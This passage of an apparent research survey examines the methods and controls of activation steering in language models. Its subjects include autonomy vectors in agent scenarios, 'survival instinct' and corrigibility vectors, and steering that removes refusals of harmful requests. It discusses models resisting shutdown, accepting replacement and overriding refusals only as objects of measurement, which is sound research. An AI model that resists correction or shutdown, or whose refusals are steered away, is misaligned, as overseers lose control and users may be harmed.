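*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes two ways steering can affect an answer, which make its timing worth testing. Steering the prompt's tokens affects the answer indirectly, because later tokens attend to them. Continuing to steer during generation also changes the new tokens' activations directly.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) separated these routes in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. This model combines attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from token to token. Yap trained probes on SAE features to predict five traits, such as autonomy and eagerness to use tools, and converted each probe into a steering vector. The model then worked through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help.

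The table gives the effects of the autonomy vector at a coefficient of 2, measured in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation).

| When the vector was added | Requests for help | Other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt and generating | −0.76 | +1.01 |
| Reading the prompt only | −0.64 | +0.61 |
| Generating only | −0.20 | +0.02 |

Steering throughout raised the average number of other tool calls per scenario from 0.30 to 2.10, while steering only during generation gave an average of 0.32. Yap concludes that the choice between asking and acting is fixed while the model processes the prompt, and that the recurrent layers carry this choice forward.

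The null result is evidence about timing, but this conclusion goes further than the result supports. Yap tested generation-only steering for one vector at two strengths. With 50 scenarios per condition, the standard error of d is about 0.2, so a true effect of 0.4 would be compatible with the data. Steering during generation may also have changed far fewer tokens than steering the prompt, which includes descriptions of all the tools. If generation steering had no effect, adding it to prompt steering should have changed nothing, but the average number of other tool calls was 1.16 with prompt steering alone and 2.10 with both.

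The study's other main result concerns two traits, risk-taking and eagerness to use tools, that probes predicted about equally well. Both probes used features from the same SAE at layer 21, and they explained 79.5% and 79.2% of the variance in their labels. The steering vectors had similar norms and were nearly at right angles to each other. At its best setting, the tool-use vector raised the number of other tool calls by d = 0.39, while the risk vector's effect is listed as 0.00. Yap infers that the risk direction predicts behaviour without causing it.

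The joy vector at layer 27 is good evidence that a direction can be readable without being effective, but the risk vector is weaker evidence. Steering with it did change behaviour. The model asked for help less often, and in the condition Yap reports, it made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. When Yap compared all five vectors at a coefficient of 2, the risk vector also had an effect of +0.26 on other tool calls, against +0.62 for the tool-use vector. With standard errors of about 0.2, that gap could be chance. Yap also ran no random vectors, so it is unclear how much of either effect came from disturbance.

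### Choosing the best of 32 layers

Researchers rarely know the right layer in advance, so they try many. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the researchers who introduced contrastive activation addition swept every layer and chose the one with the largest effect. The same arithmetic applies here as for Raj's 72 settings. If the errors are independent across 32 layers, the best result of a vector that does nothing averages about 2.1 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 3 percentage points at each layer, the researcher will typically report a gain of about 6 points. The chance that at least one layer passes a 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

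Real layers are not independent, so the inflation is usually smaller, and its size varies widely. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured it for probes on models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on test data instead of validation data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output only because of this choice. For probes on language models, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports an average gap of 4.3% between validation and test results, with a maximum of 14.1%, because the best layers differed very little.

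The usual remedy, which Raj also used, is to fix the choice of layer before testing on new prompts. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) also fixes the token position, but still reports results for every layer so that readers can tell a broad plateau from a single chance peak. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) avoids the search by using the layer just past the middle of every model, though this rule may miss the layers where steering works in some models. For its main models, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) instead picked layers where the behaviour under study was most frequent or easiest to interpret, and acknowledges that this could introduce bias.

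Freezing the layer removes the luck from the steering vector's result, but the comparison with random vectors can still be unfair. The frozen layer is the one that suits the steering vector best, and a random vector might have had more effect elsewhere. The control vectors therefore need the same search:

1. Try each control vector at every layer and strength where the steering vector was tried, on the selection prompts.
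2. Freeze the best setting for each control vector separately.
3. Measure all the vectors on the test prompts, each at its own frozen setting, and rank the steering vector among them.

With 32 layers and 99 control vectors, the first step requires 3,168 sets of runs for each strength. It takes less compute to search with a small sample of prompts and run the full test only on the frozen settings.

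## Survival-instinct and corrigibility vectors: matching disruption, labels and answer format

Four commonly used steering vectors have names that sound like goals or motives: survival instinct, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), myopic reward (preferring an immediate reward to a larger later one) and coordination with other AIs. A vector that gave a model the goal of surviving would be a much stronger example of goal change than one that made it write about weddings. Researchers have also tested these vectors against stricter controls than most, including random vectors that disturb the model's output as much as the steering vector does.

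### What the labels mean

Rimsky and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). It uses questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For example, a question might ask whether an AI would agree to be replaced by a better model, with the options yes and no. The researcher runs the model on the question with each answer appended, records the activation at the answer, and subtracts the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The average difference over hundreds of questions is the survival-instinct vector. To steer the model, the researcher multiplies this vector by a coefficient and adds it to the activations at each position from the start of the model's own answer.

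Papers differ on which answer counts as positive for survival instinct. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), the positive side is a desire to avoid being shut down. The positive system prompt in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* instead describes a model that is "happy to be turned off or destroyed". The scoring guide in *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also gives higher survival-instinct scores to answers that accept deactivation. Readers therefore have to check the sign before comparing two results.

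Corrigibility is even less uniform. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* lists separate question sets for accepting a more helpful goal, a neutral goal and a more dangerous goal. A sensible model might accept the more helpful goal and reject the more dangerous one, so a single corrigibility score can obscure opposite responses.

### Choosing a vector within a capability budget

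Raj built vectors for these four behaviours and for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The score for each question is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, counting only the two options:

π = e^(z⁺)/(e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's raw scores for the two answers. The gain is the average change in π in the intended direction, so a fall in π counts as a gain when the aim is to reduce the behaviour.

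Building the vector, choosing the layer and running the final test each used a separate set of questions. These sets had 572, 191 and 190 questions for survival instinct, but only 204, 68 and 68 for corrigibility. The best layers for survival instinct were 11, 13 and 15 in the three 32-layer models and 19 in the 28-layer Qwen model.

With the layer fixed, Raj chose the coefficient under a capability budget, a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose on three standard benchmarks. The coefficient had to satisfy

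min over benchmarks of (lower confidence bound on the accuracy change) ≥ −ε

where ε was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the coefficients that passed, the one with the largest gain won, and if none was useful the model stayed unsteered. Under the 1-point budget this happened in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

Using the lower bound instead of the estimate makes the budget strict. Suppose steering flips 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, equally often from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The standard error of the accuracy change is √(0.05/1,500), or about 0.6 points, so the lower bound is about a point below the estimate. A vector that does no net harm would therefore fail a 1-point budget roughly half the time.

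The looser budgets held up better on new questions. At 3 points, 40 of 55 nonzero settings kept their effect on behaviour and stayed within the budget, and at 5 points, 43 of 56 did. But the budget doesn't limit kinds of disruption it doesn't measure. Under the 3-point budget, perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) still rose by 6.6% on average, and rose more at higher relative strengths.

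### Three controls for the same vector

The three budgets produced 109 distinct nonzero settings. At each setting, Raj compared the steering vector with three kinds of control, using 20 of each. The equal-norm controls are random vectors with the same length as the steering vector.

For the shuffled-label controls, the positive answer to each question is chosen at random, and the rebuilt vector is scaled to the same length. These controls test whether the effect depends on labeling the answers correctly or only on building a vector from these questions and answers.

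The equal-disruption controls match the effect on unrelated output instead of the length, using the KL divergence defined earlier:

κ = average over unrelated prompts of KL(p without steering ‖ p with steering)

Raj measured κ for the steering vector on 48 questions, eight from each of the six other behaviours. For each random direction, Raj then searched for a coefficient that brought κ within 10% of that value, without using any test questions for the target behaviour. The search succeeded for 94.7% of the random vectors overall, but for only 82.0% in Mistral.

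This control comes from Luo and colleagues, who tuned each coefficient on neutral prompts until κ, averaged over the next 16 tokens, lay between 0.09 and 0.11. For small interventions,

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where v is the vector, c is its coefficient and F is a matrix that records how strongly the output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 25 times as large for a steering vector as for a random vector of the same length. At equal norm, the random vector then disturbs the output only 1/25 as much, and its coefficient must be five times as large to catch up. Once κ is equal, the remaining difference between two vectors is how well each lines up with the behaviour score, which is what a test of specificity should measure.

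### What the 109 comparisons show

Against the steering vectors' average gain of 0.124 on the test questions, every kind of control averaged below 0.005.

That contrast is less informative than it looks. The effects of shuffled vectors tend to cancel when averaged, as those of ordinary random vectors do. Raj also averages attempts to increase a behaviour with attempts to reduce it. If every disturbance made the survival answer 5 percentage points more likely, the controls would score +0.05 on attempts to increase it and −0.05 on attempts to reduce it, averaging zero. Luo and colleagues steered in one direction only, and their disruption-matched random vectors averaged about a quarter of the steering vector's effect.

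It is more useful to ask how often the steering vector beat the upper end of the controls, which Raj set at their 97.5th percentile:

| Control | All 109 settings | Llama 3.1 8B only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal norm | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| Equal disruption | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Shuffled labels | 72.5% | 53.1% |

With 20 controls, the 97.5th percentile falls between the largest and second-largest values under the usual interpolation. Another vector from the same family would exceed that point between 1 and 2 times in 21, so the chance rate is 5% to 10%, not 2.5%. Chance would give about 5 to 10 successes in 109. Even the lowest result in the table, 79 successes, is far above this, though the settings are not independent because many share a vector and a layer. The evidence for any single setting is weak because the smallest possible p-value from the rank test is 1/21.

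Controls with fewer random directions are less informative. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a story-writing model towards events that change relationships between characters. Their only random direction reduced the share of such events at the two highest strengths, and with a single draw they could not tell whether this effect was typical.

Raj reports the control results by model but not by behaviour. The results show that the seven kinds of vector usually beat their controls, but not whether the survival-instinct and corrigibility vectors did better or worse than the rest.

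### Why shuffled labels are the hardest to beat

Shuffling the labels removes less of the original direction than one might expect. Luo and colleagues worked out how much survives. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, and u the direction of the average difference. The cosine between a shuffled vector and the original then has a standard deviation of roughly

A = rms(dᵢ·u)/rms(‖dᵢ‖)

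where rms is the root mean square over pairs. If every difference has length 10 and extends 6 units along the average direction, A is 0.6, and a typical shuffled vector has a cosine of about 0.6 or −0.6 with the original. Using more pairs does not help. The shuffled vector's component along u and its total length both shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, so their ratio stays the same.

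For the anti-sycophancy vector that Luo and colleagues tested most fully, A was 0.606 and a quarter of the shuffled vectors had cosines above 0.5 with the original. Across 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer, all in Qwen models, the standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. If Raj's vectors are similar, about five of each set of 20 shuffled controls were nearly the same as the steering vector. The 53.1% for Llama 3.1 may then mean only that the steering vectors did not outperform near-copies of themselves.

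One remedy is to flip exactly half of the pairs instead of tossing a coin for each. Whatever all the pairs have in common then cancels exactly, leaving only the variation between pairs. Luo and colleagues used these balanced shuffles, with eight flips in every block of 16, to check whether any vector could pass their full set of tests. A vector for continuing English text in French passed in both models they tried. The tests are therefore demanding but can be passed, although a small departure from the assumptions behind the shuffling would be enough to overturn these passes.

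They also reversed their anti-sycophancy vector. The original moved the score by 4.23 and the reversed vector moved it by −3.90. General disturbance could not easily produce nearly equal and opposite effects, so the vector's direction mattered, even though some shuffled controls matched its effect.

### Letters, words and codewords

None of these controls changes the answer format. Gao and colleagues, whose reassigned letters showed that vectors for social norms mostly pushed towards the old letters, also replaced the letters altogether. With the vectors unchanged, they scored the same test items in four formats:

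| Format | How the model answers "expected" | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters | C | 4.94 |
| Reversed letters | A | 0.00 |
| Direct words | "expected" | 5.49 |
| Opaque codewords | "wug", after a key that defines it | 4.71 |

The effect is how much more the vector increases support for the intended meaning than a random vector of equal norm does. Gao and colleagues divided this difference by its standard deviation across test items, then averaged the result over four models, three pairs of labels and five random vectors.

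The vector steered more than a letter, despite the result in the second row. A vector that only favoured C would not have affected "expected" or "wug", and this one had large effects on both. The pattern fits a vector with two components, one for the meaning and one for the letter. With the original letters, both components push the same way. The reversed format swaps A (originally taboo) and C (originally expected), so for a vector meant to move the model from taboo to expected, any push towards the old letter is an equal push away from the intended meaning. The average of zero also combines positive and negative effects, with only six to eight of the 12 combinations of model and label pair positive, depending on the random vector.

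A vector could also make the word "expected" more likely without encoding anything about norms. To test this, Gao and colleagues built a vector from the label words alone, with no scenario. It raised support for the intended word by 2.62 log-likelihood units but had an effect of at most 0.28 in the other formats. The original vectors worked with codewords, so they do more than promote a word.

### Does the letter problem affect survival instinct?

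Gao and colleagues did not test survival instinct or corrigibility, and confusion between an answer's letter and its meaning is probably a smaller problem for Raj's vectors. Gao and colleagues built their vector from social-norm questions in which C always meant "expected", so the letter and the meaning could not be separated. Raj scores the answer that shows the behaviour, whichever letter it has. If that answer is A about as often as B, the difference between the letters mostly cancels in the vector, and a preference for A raises the score on some test questions but lowers it on others.

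Gao and colleagues tested this kind of balancing by rebuilding their vectors as averages over all six assignments of letters to meanings. This weakened the influence of the old letters in every model, and in three of the four, the balanced vector followed the meaning more than the letter.

After the researchers equalised the vectors' norms, the meaning had more influence than the letter halfway through the network, but less at three-quarters of the depth. For Llama and Mistral, Raj chose layers at 35% to 52% of the depth, where the letter effect should be smaller, but for Qwen the layers were at 63% to 70%.

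The most direct evidence comes from published contrastive vectors for hallucination and refusal in two Llama 2 models. When Gao and colleagues swapped the answer labels A and B, the vectors' effects were 0.94 to 1.10 times their original size, so a preference for one letter cannot explain them. But passing this test did not guarantee an effect on free text. Averaged over the two models, the refusal vector greatly increased support for the refusing answer in two-option questions but lowered the refusal score of open answers by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The sycophancy vector did not increase support for the sycophantic answer in two-option questions, but it raised the sycophancy score of open answers by 1.11.

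Raj's free-text tests also gave mixed results. Steering away from sycophancy lowered its average score from 2.29 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. Steering away from refusal also lowered its score, but steering towards it lowered the score slightly too, from 2.62 to 2.51. Raj ran no free-text tests for survival instinct, corrigibility, myopic reward or AI coordination.

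A gain in probability can leave even the two-option answers unchanged. If the survival answer rises from 30% to 42%, the other answer is still more likely. Luo and colleagues saw a similar result on a new set of factual claims, where their vector moved Qwen3-14B's relative support for the correct answer in the intended direction but did not reliably change how many answers were correct.

### When the researcher trains the coefficient

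So far, the coefficient has been a single number, the same for every token. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, instead let it depend on the activation:

h' = h + (c·[h, 1])d

Here d is a fixed steering direction of length one, and [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 appended. The researchers trained a separate c at each layer on ten example completions per task. The intervention has the same form as a ROME edit, with c determining when and how strongly to intervene and d determining what to add.

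They tried this on 11 tasks, such as solving problems step by step, translating and avoiding refusals, without naming the task in the prompt. They compared directions from a concept classifier with random ones. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Concept direction, fixed coefficient | Random direction, fixed coefficient | Concept direction, trained coefficient | Random direction, trained coefficient |
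|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 32.0 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 35.6 | 88.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 24.7 | 83.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 22.9 | 58.9 | 46.5 |

Random directions with a fixed coefficient barely helped. In Qwen they scored 32.0%, about the same as the unsteered model. With trained coefficients they scored 72.4%, higher than the concept directions with a fixed coefficient. Changing a single neuron at each layer worked about as well as a random direction.

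This happens because c has enough trained values to store what the ten examples teach, while the random direction lets c affect later layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so c contains 32 × 4,097, or 131,104, trained values. The coefficients also have to vary with context. With one fixed coefficient per layer, trained on the same examples, even the concept directions averaged only 36% to 54%.

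Random directions worked much better for some behaviors than for others. Averaged over the models, they raised accuracy on step-by-step mathematics by 50 points, compared with 52 for the concept direction. For ornate vocabulary, random directions gained 7 points and the concept direction 70. For complying with harmful requests, random directions gained 27 points and the concept direction 72.

These results show that a random control needs the same optimisation as the real intervention, as with Wang and Veitch's randomly chosen attention heads. In Qwen, the gap between a concept direction with a trained coefficient and random directions with a fixed coefficient is 86.5 − 32.0 = 54.5 points, and a researcher might attribute all of it to the concept. Training the coefficients of the random directions as well reduces the gap to 14.1 points.

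Raj's comparison avoids this problem because every vector had a single fixed coefficient, though the layer used was the one that suited the steering vector. The conclusion may not carry over to more flexible methods. If someone trained coefficients on examples of a model resisting shutdown, the model might learn to resist through almost any direction, and calling that direction a survival instinct would not explain the behavior.

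### From survival answers to a survival goal

A survival-instinct vector that passed all these controls would have a specific effect on how a model answers questions about its own survival, one not explained by the vector's size, the disruption it causes or the letters of the answers. There would still be several possible explanations other than a survival goal.

In many questions about shutdown, the answer that favours survival also rejects a human proposal, so a vector for disagreement would score well on a test of survival instinct. A mirrored test, like the one Luo and colleagues used for sycophancy, can separate the two concepts. Agreeing should favour survival in half of the questions, and refusing should favour it in the other half.

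Raj comes closest to an unrelated-concept control by steering with one behaviour's vector and scoring another behaviour. Across 1,176 such measurements, the average size of the change peaked at about 0.036, at 42% of the model's depth, and was at most 0.016 at the other depths tested. The matching vector produced a much larger average gain of 0.124, which suggests that the vectors are not interchangeable. The comparison is not direct, however, because the cross-behaviour tests all used a relative strength of 0.20, while the settings behind the 0.124 varied in strength. Some of the seven behaviours are also related, since accepting shutdown counts towards corrigibility and against survival instinct.

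Alternatively, the vector may push towards the survival answer whatever the situation. A model with a survival goal should respond to consequences, so it should resist deleting a file only when that would shut it down. Gao and colleagues ran the equivalent test for social norms, using pairs of scenarios in which the same behaviour had a different status. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. Their vectors raised the model's support for "expected", but the model was no better at telling which scenario in a pair deserved the higher rating than it was with random vectors. Raj's survival-instinct score is an average over all the questions, so a uniform push towards the survival answer would raise it just as a survival goal would.

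## Dose-response curves across fifty behaviours and in agents

Most of the experiments described so far tested each vector at one strength, usually the one that worked best. Repeating a test at many strengths gives a dose-response curve, which plots the measured effect against the coefficient. The curve is monotonic if it never reverses direction as the strength grows, saturating if it levels off, and an inverted U if it rises to a peak and then falls.

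Steering effects tend to rise with strength at first. A smooth rise looks like good evidence of a cause, as it does when a larger dose of a drug has a larger effect. In free text, however, the effects often fall again at higher strengths, and the shape of the curve depends on both the measurement and the model.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours included personas such as pirates, personality traits, misalignment behaviours such as deception, styles such as capital letters, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they built a contrastive vector at layer 15 and added it there with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

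As the steering coefficient increased, the trait score rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell sharply throughout and were close to zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly those involving format and style, benefited from stronger steering. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead.

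The trait score can fall because the answers stop making sense, even if the vector still pushes towards the trait. A judge can find deception only in a coherent answer, so an answer that repeats one word will score low for almost any trait. Scoring only the coherent answers would help, but it would also drop the prompts that the vector disturbs most, leaving a different set of prompts at each strength.

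For some traits, damage may raise the score instead. Steering increased hallucination by more than 60 points over prompting, and a model too damaged to follow the question may well make things up. Bas and Novak report no random-vector controls and tested only positive coefficients, so we can't tell from their curves how much of this increase was specific to the hallucination vector.

The shape of the curves is also more trustworthy than the ranking of the behaviours, because two analyses gave rankings that are hard to reconcile. Personality traits peaked lower than personas in the analysis of coefficients, but in the comparison with prompting, steering gave personality traits an average score of 90.8 and personas only 67.1.

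### How the measurement shapes the curve

In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) obtained much cleaner curves. They studied how seven models represent time horizons, such as whether someone puts money into savings "this afternoon" or "in five years". They raised a steering coefficient from 0 to 1 in ten steps and used a linear probe at the final layer to estimate the probability of a long horizon. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve for every layer of every model, with two kinds of prompt. Across the 468 fits, the median R² (the share of the variation the curve explains) was 0.99999.

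The measurement makes such a fit likely. A linear probe computes

P(long) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the final activation, and w and b are fixed numbers the probe learned in training. If steering changes h in proportion to the coefficient, w·h + b changes linearly with the coefficient and P follows an exact logistic curve. The good fit suggests that the later layers passed the change on roughly in proportion, but it does not show that the model uses the time horizon to decide anything.

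Gupta and Shenk also copied only the component along the short-to-long axis from one run into another and measured the change in the output probabilities. The KL divergence was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ in the other models. They could not tell whether this was a real property of Llama or a fault in the run. If it is real, Llama's short-to-long direction resembles the joy vector at layer 27, which was easy to read but had little effect. They acknowledge that a stronger claim would require an analysis of behaviour.

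The same intervention can therefore produce several different curves:

| What the researcher measures | Likely curve | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How far the activation moves at the steered layer | Straight line | Twice the vector moves it twice as far |
| Difference between the raw scores of two answers | Nearly straight at first | The network responds almost linearly to small changes |
| Probability of one of two answers | S-shaped, then flat | A probability cannot go below 0 or above 1 |
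| A judge's score for a trait in free text | Inverted U | The trait grows until the text breaks down |

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports two of these measurements for uniform steering at layer 32. A measure of how far the activations moved grew steadily with the coefficient, to about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts text, also rose at high coefficients. A researcher who plotted only the activation measure would have missed this reason to stop raising the coefficient.

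An intervention's effect can also saturate inside the network. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), the internal change levelled off almost immediately as the researchers raised a scaling factor, so the factor worked like an on/off switch. But steering more layers increased the change smoothly. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the researcher varied the wrong setting.

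### Prompts that move the wrong way

These curves average over many prompts, so they can rise steadily even while some prompts move in the opposite direction. Tan and colleagues studied this problem in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They measured the difference between the raw scores of the two answer options at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. According to *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026), they then fitted a line to these differences and called its slope the steerability.

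Measuring a slope for each prompt can reveal prompts on which the vector has the wrong effect, even when the average curve looks right. Suppose that, at some coefficient, a vector raises the probability of the survival answer by 20 percentage points on 60 prompts and lowers it by 10 points on 40 others. The average gain is 8 points. If each effect grows in proportion to the coefficient, the average curve is a straight upward line, although the vector lowers the probability on two-fifths of the prompts.

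Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes earlier findings that steering that helps on average often has little effect on individual examples, or the opposite of the intended effect. In their tests, Tan and colleagues could not steer some behaviours at all. Bas and Novak add that, for some concepts, steering in these tests had the opposite effect overall.

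Braun used 36 sets of two-option questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants to study why steering is sometimes unreliable. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well. Researchers can compute both quantities before steering, which suggests using them to check in advance whether steering is likely to be reliable.

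Averaging can also make an abrupt change look gradual. Suppose each of 100 prompts switches suddenly from one answer to another, ten of them at each coefficient from 1 to 10. The average rate of the second answer then rises by 10 percentage points per step, although no prompt responds gradually. A smooth average is therefore not enough to show that the model becomes steadily more committed to a goal on any given prompt.

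One way to keep this information is to record the lowest strength at which each prompt switches. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) recorded this for refusal, testing every whole-number strength within a range. Its main score counts a prompt as switched if any of those strengths produced the target response without degenerate text. This gives each vector many attempts per prompt, so control vectors need the same number of attempts.

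### Why equal steps do not give equal turns

Adding a vector at right angles to an activation lengthens it and turns it by the angle whose tangent is the relative strength. For an activation of norm 100:

| Norm of added vector | Turn | New norm | Original activation's contribution after rescaling to norm 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7° | 100.5 | 99.5 |
| 50 | 26.6° | 111.8 | 89.4 |
| 200 | 63.4° | 223.6 | 44.7 |

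Going from 50 to 200 makes the vector four times as long but the turn only 2.4 times as large. The turn never reaches 90 degrees, however long the vector is.

The last column helps explain why coherence collapses, since the network rescales each activation before a layer processes it. At norm 200, less than half of the original contribution remains. At higher strengths, the activations for all prompts become nearly the same, so the output can hardly depend on the question. Bas and Novak's falling relevance scores fit this account.

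Weak steering does much less damage relative to its intended effect. By the formula behind Luo and colleagues' disruption matching, doubling a small coefficient quadruples the disturbance to the output probabilities but only doubles the difference between two answers' raw scores. Pinto cites a theoretical result by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that supports this. Under its assumptions, the average damage to text prediction has no term proportional to the coefficient. As the coefficient increases, the intended effect can therefore grow faster than the damage at first, before the damage catches up.

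Real steering vectors are rarely at exact right angles to the activation. Let c₀ be the cosine between the two before steering, and let g be the relative strength. Pinto gives the new cosine as

cos θ = (c₀ + g)/√(1 + 2c₀g + g²)

At a relative strength of 0.5, an activation whose cosine similarity with the steering vector starts at −0.3 ends at 0.21, while one that starts at 0.3 ends at 0.64. Activation norms also vary between tokens. A vector of norm 50 rotates a perpendicular activation of norm 50 by 45 degrees, but rotates a perpendicular activation of norm 200 by only 14 degrees. The same coefficient therefore rotates activations by different amounts across tokens and prompts, which may explain some of the variation between examples.

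Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether angle or norm matters more, using seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the direction of an activation identified the concept almost as well as probes given the whole activation. Probes given only the norm did little better than chance.

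They then fixed the angle to the steering vector and scaled the activation norm by factors from 0.9 to 1.2. At the strongest setting, a cosine of 0.7, the activations with the largest norm gave the lowest perplexity in every test. A modestly larger norm reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little effect on the intended behaviour. For these concepts, the meaning depended mostly on the angle, and the norm affected fluency.

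Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for other information. Another possibility is that later layers add updates of roughly their usual size, which change a longer activation less. Their results do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, plain addition changes both the direction and the norm of the activation. If an activation of norm 100 starts at a right angle to the steering direction, reaching a cosine of 0.7 with that direction requires adding a vector of norm 98, which raises the activation's norm to 140.

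### Raw and normalised coefficients

Coefficients are also hard to compare between vectors because vectors differ in length. Researchers can add αv, where v is the raw difference between two averages, or first divide v by its norm, which makes α the length of the change. With a raw vector, the length is α‖v‖, so a vector of norm 20 with a coefficient of 5 moves the activation as far as a vector of norm 10 with a coefficient of 10. The longer vector appears more efficient even if its direction is no better. Bodin and colleagues normalised their vectors before comparing those built from different datasets.

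This matters for one of Bas and Novak's conclusions. For their "vegan" persona, vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients, which they attribute to reduced noise allowing stronger steering. But they also report that the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples, so the same coefficient steered the model less strongly.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose the true difference has norm 5 and each example adds independent noise of norm 20. Averaging n examples gives a vector of norm about √(25 + 400/n), which is 8.1 for 10 examples and 5.4 for 100. Multiplying the first vector by 4 or the second by 6 gives a norm of about 32, so the best coefficient could rise from 4 to 6 without any stronger steering. The larger sample would still give a better direction, with a cosine of 0.93 to the true difference instead of 0.62,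 so Bas and Novak's explanation may be partly right.

They also found no correlation between how far apart a behaviour's positive and negative examples were and its average trait score (r = −0.045). This does not show whether vector length matters, because a longer vector would move the peak of the curve to a lower coefficient without necessarily changing its height.

Measuring strength relative to the activation norm removes some of these differences. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) changed a single neuron to make a chat character more distant. They defined a dose of 0.3 as adding a change 30% as large as the residual stream's typical norm, which allows a fair comparison between neurons in the same layer.

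Models remain difficult to compare. Pinto found the strength that produced half the effect on refusal in six combinations of model and steering direction. The largest strength was 479 times the smallest in raw units, and still about 22 times the smallest after division by each model's typical activation norm. Most of that remaining spread came from one combination, as the normalised values for the other five differed by a factor of only 2.7.

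### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish two properties of a dose-response curve, potency and efficacy. A vector is more potent if it needs less strength to reach half its maximum effect. Efficacy is the size of that maximum effect. A potent vector can still have low efficacy if its maximum effect is small.

Pinto's study shows why researchers need to measure potency and efficacy separately. It steers models towards or away from refusal on the same requests in two settings, plain chat and a format for agents that use tools. An early version reports a gain ratio, the effect of steering in the agent format divided by its effect in chat. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 1.45 at the chosen steering strength. According to the latest version, this number cannot show whether potency or efficacy changed.

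A simple curve illustrates the problem:

effect = maximum × s/(s + s₅₀)

Here s is the strength and s₅₀ is the strength that produces half the maximum effect. The table compares chat with two imaginary agents, with effects in percentage points.

| Setting | Maximum | s₅₀ | Effect at 5 | Effect at 10 | Effect at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 30 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 24 |
| Agent A | 30 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 26.7 |
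| Agent B | 60 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 40 |

At a strength of 10, both agents have a gain ratio of 20/15, or 1.33. But agent A reaches half its maximum at half the strength chat needs to reach half of its own, while agent B needs twice as much as chat. As the strength rises from 5 to 40, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.11 for agent A and rises from 1.2 to 1.67 for agent B.

The latest version of Pinto's study found real examples of this. It fitted an S-shaped curve for each setting and compared the midpoints. Most models needed less strength as agents than in chat, but Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more. The study then compared the gain ratios of cases with opposite shifts at different strengths, and in 9 of 80 comparisons the ratios were statistically indistinguishable. All nine involved Llama, whose shift is no longer clearly different from zero under a stricter rule about which strengths to include.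 The examples show that the confusion can happen, but not how often it does.

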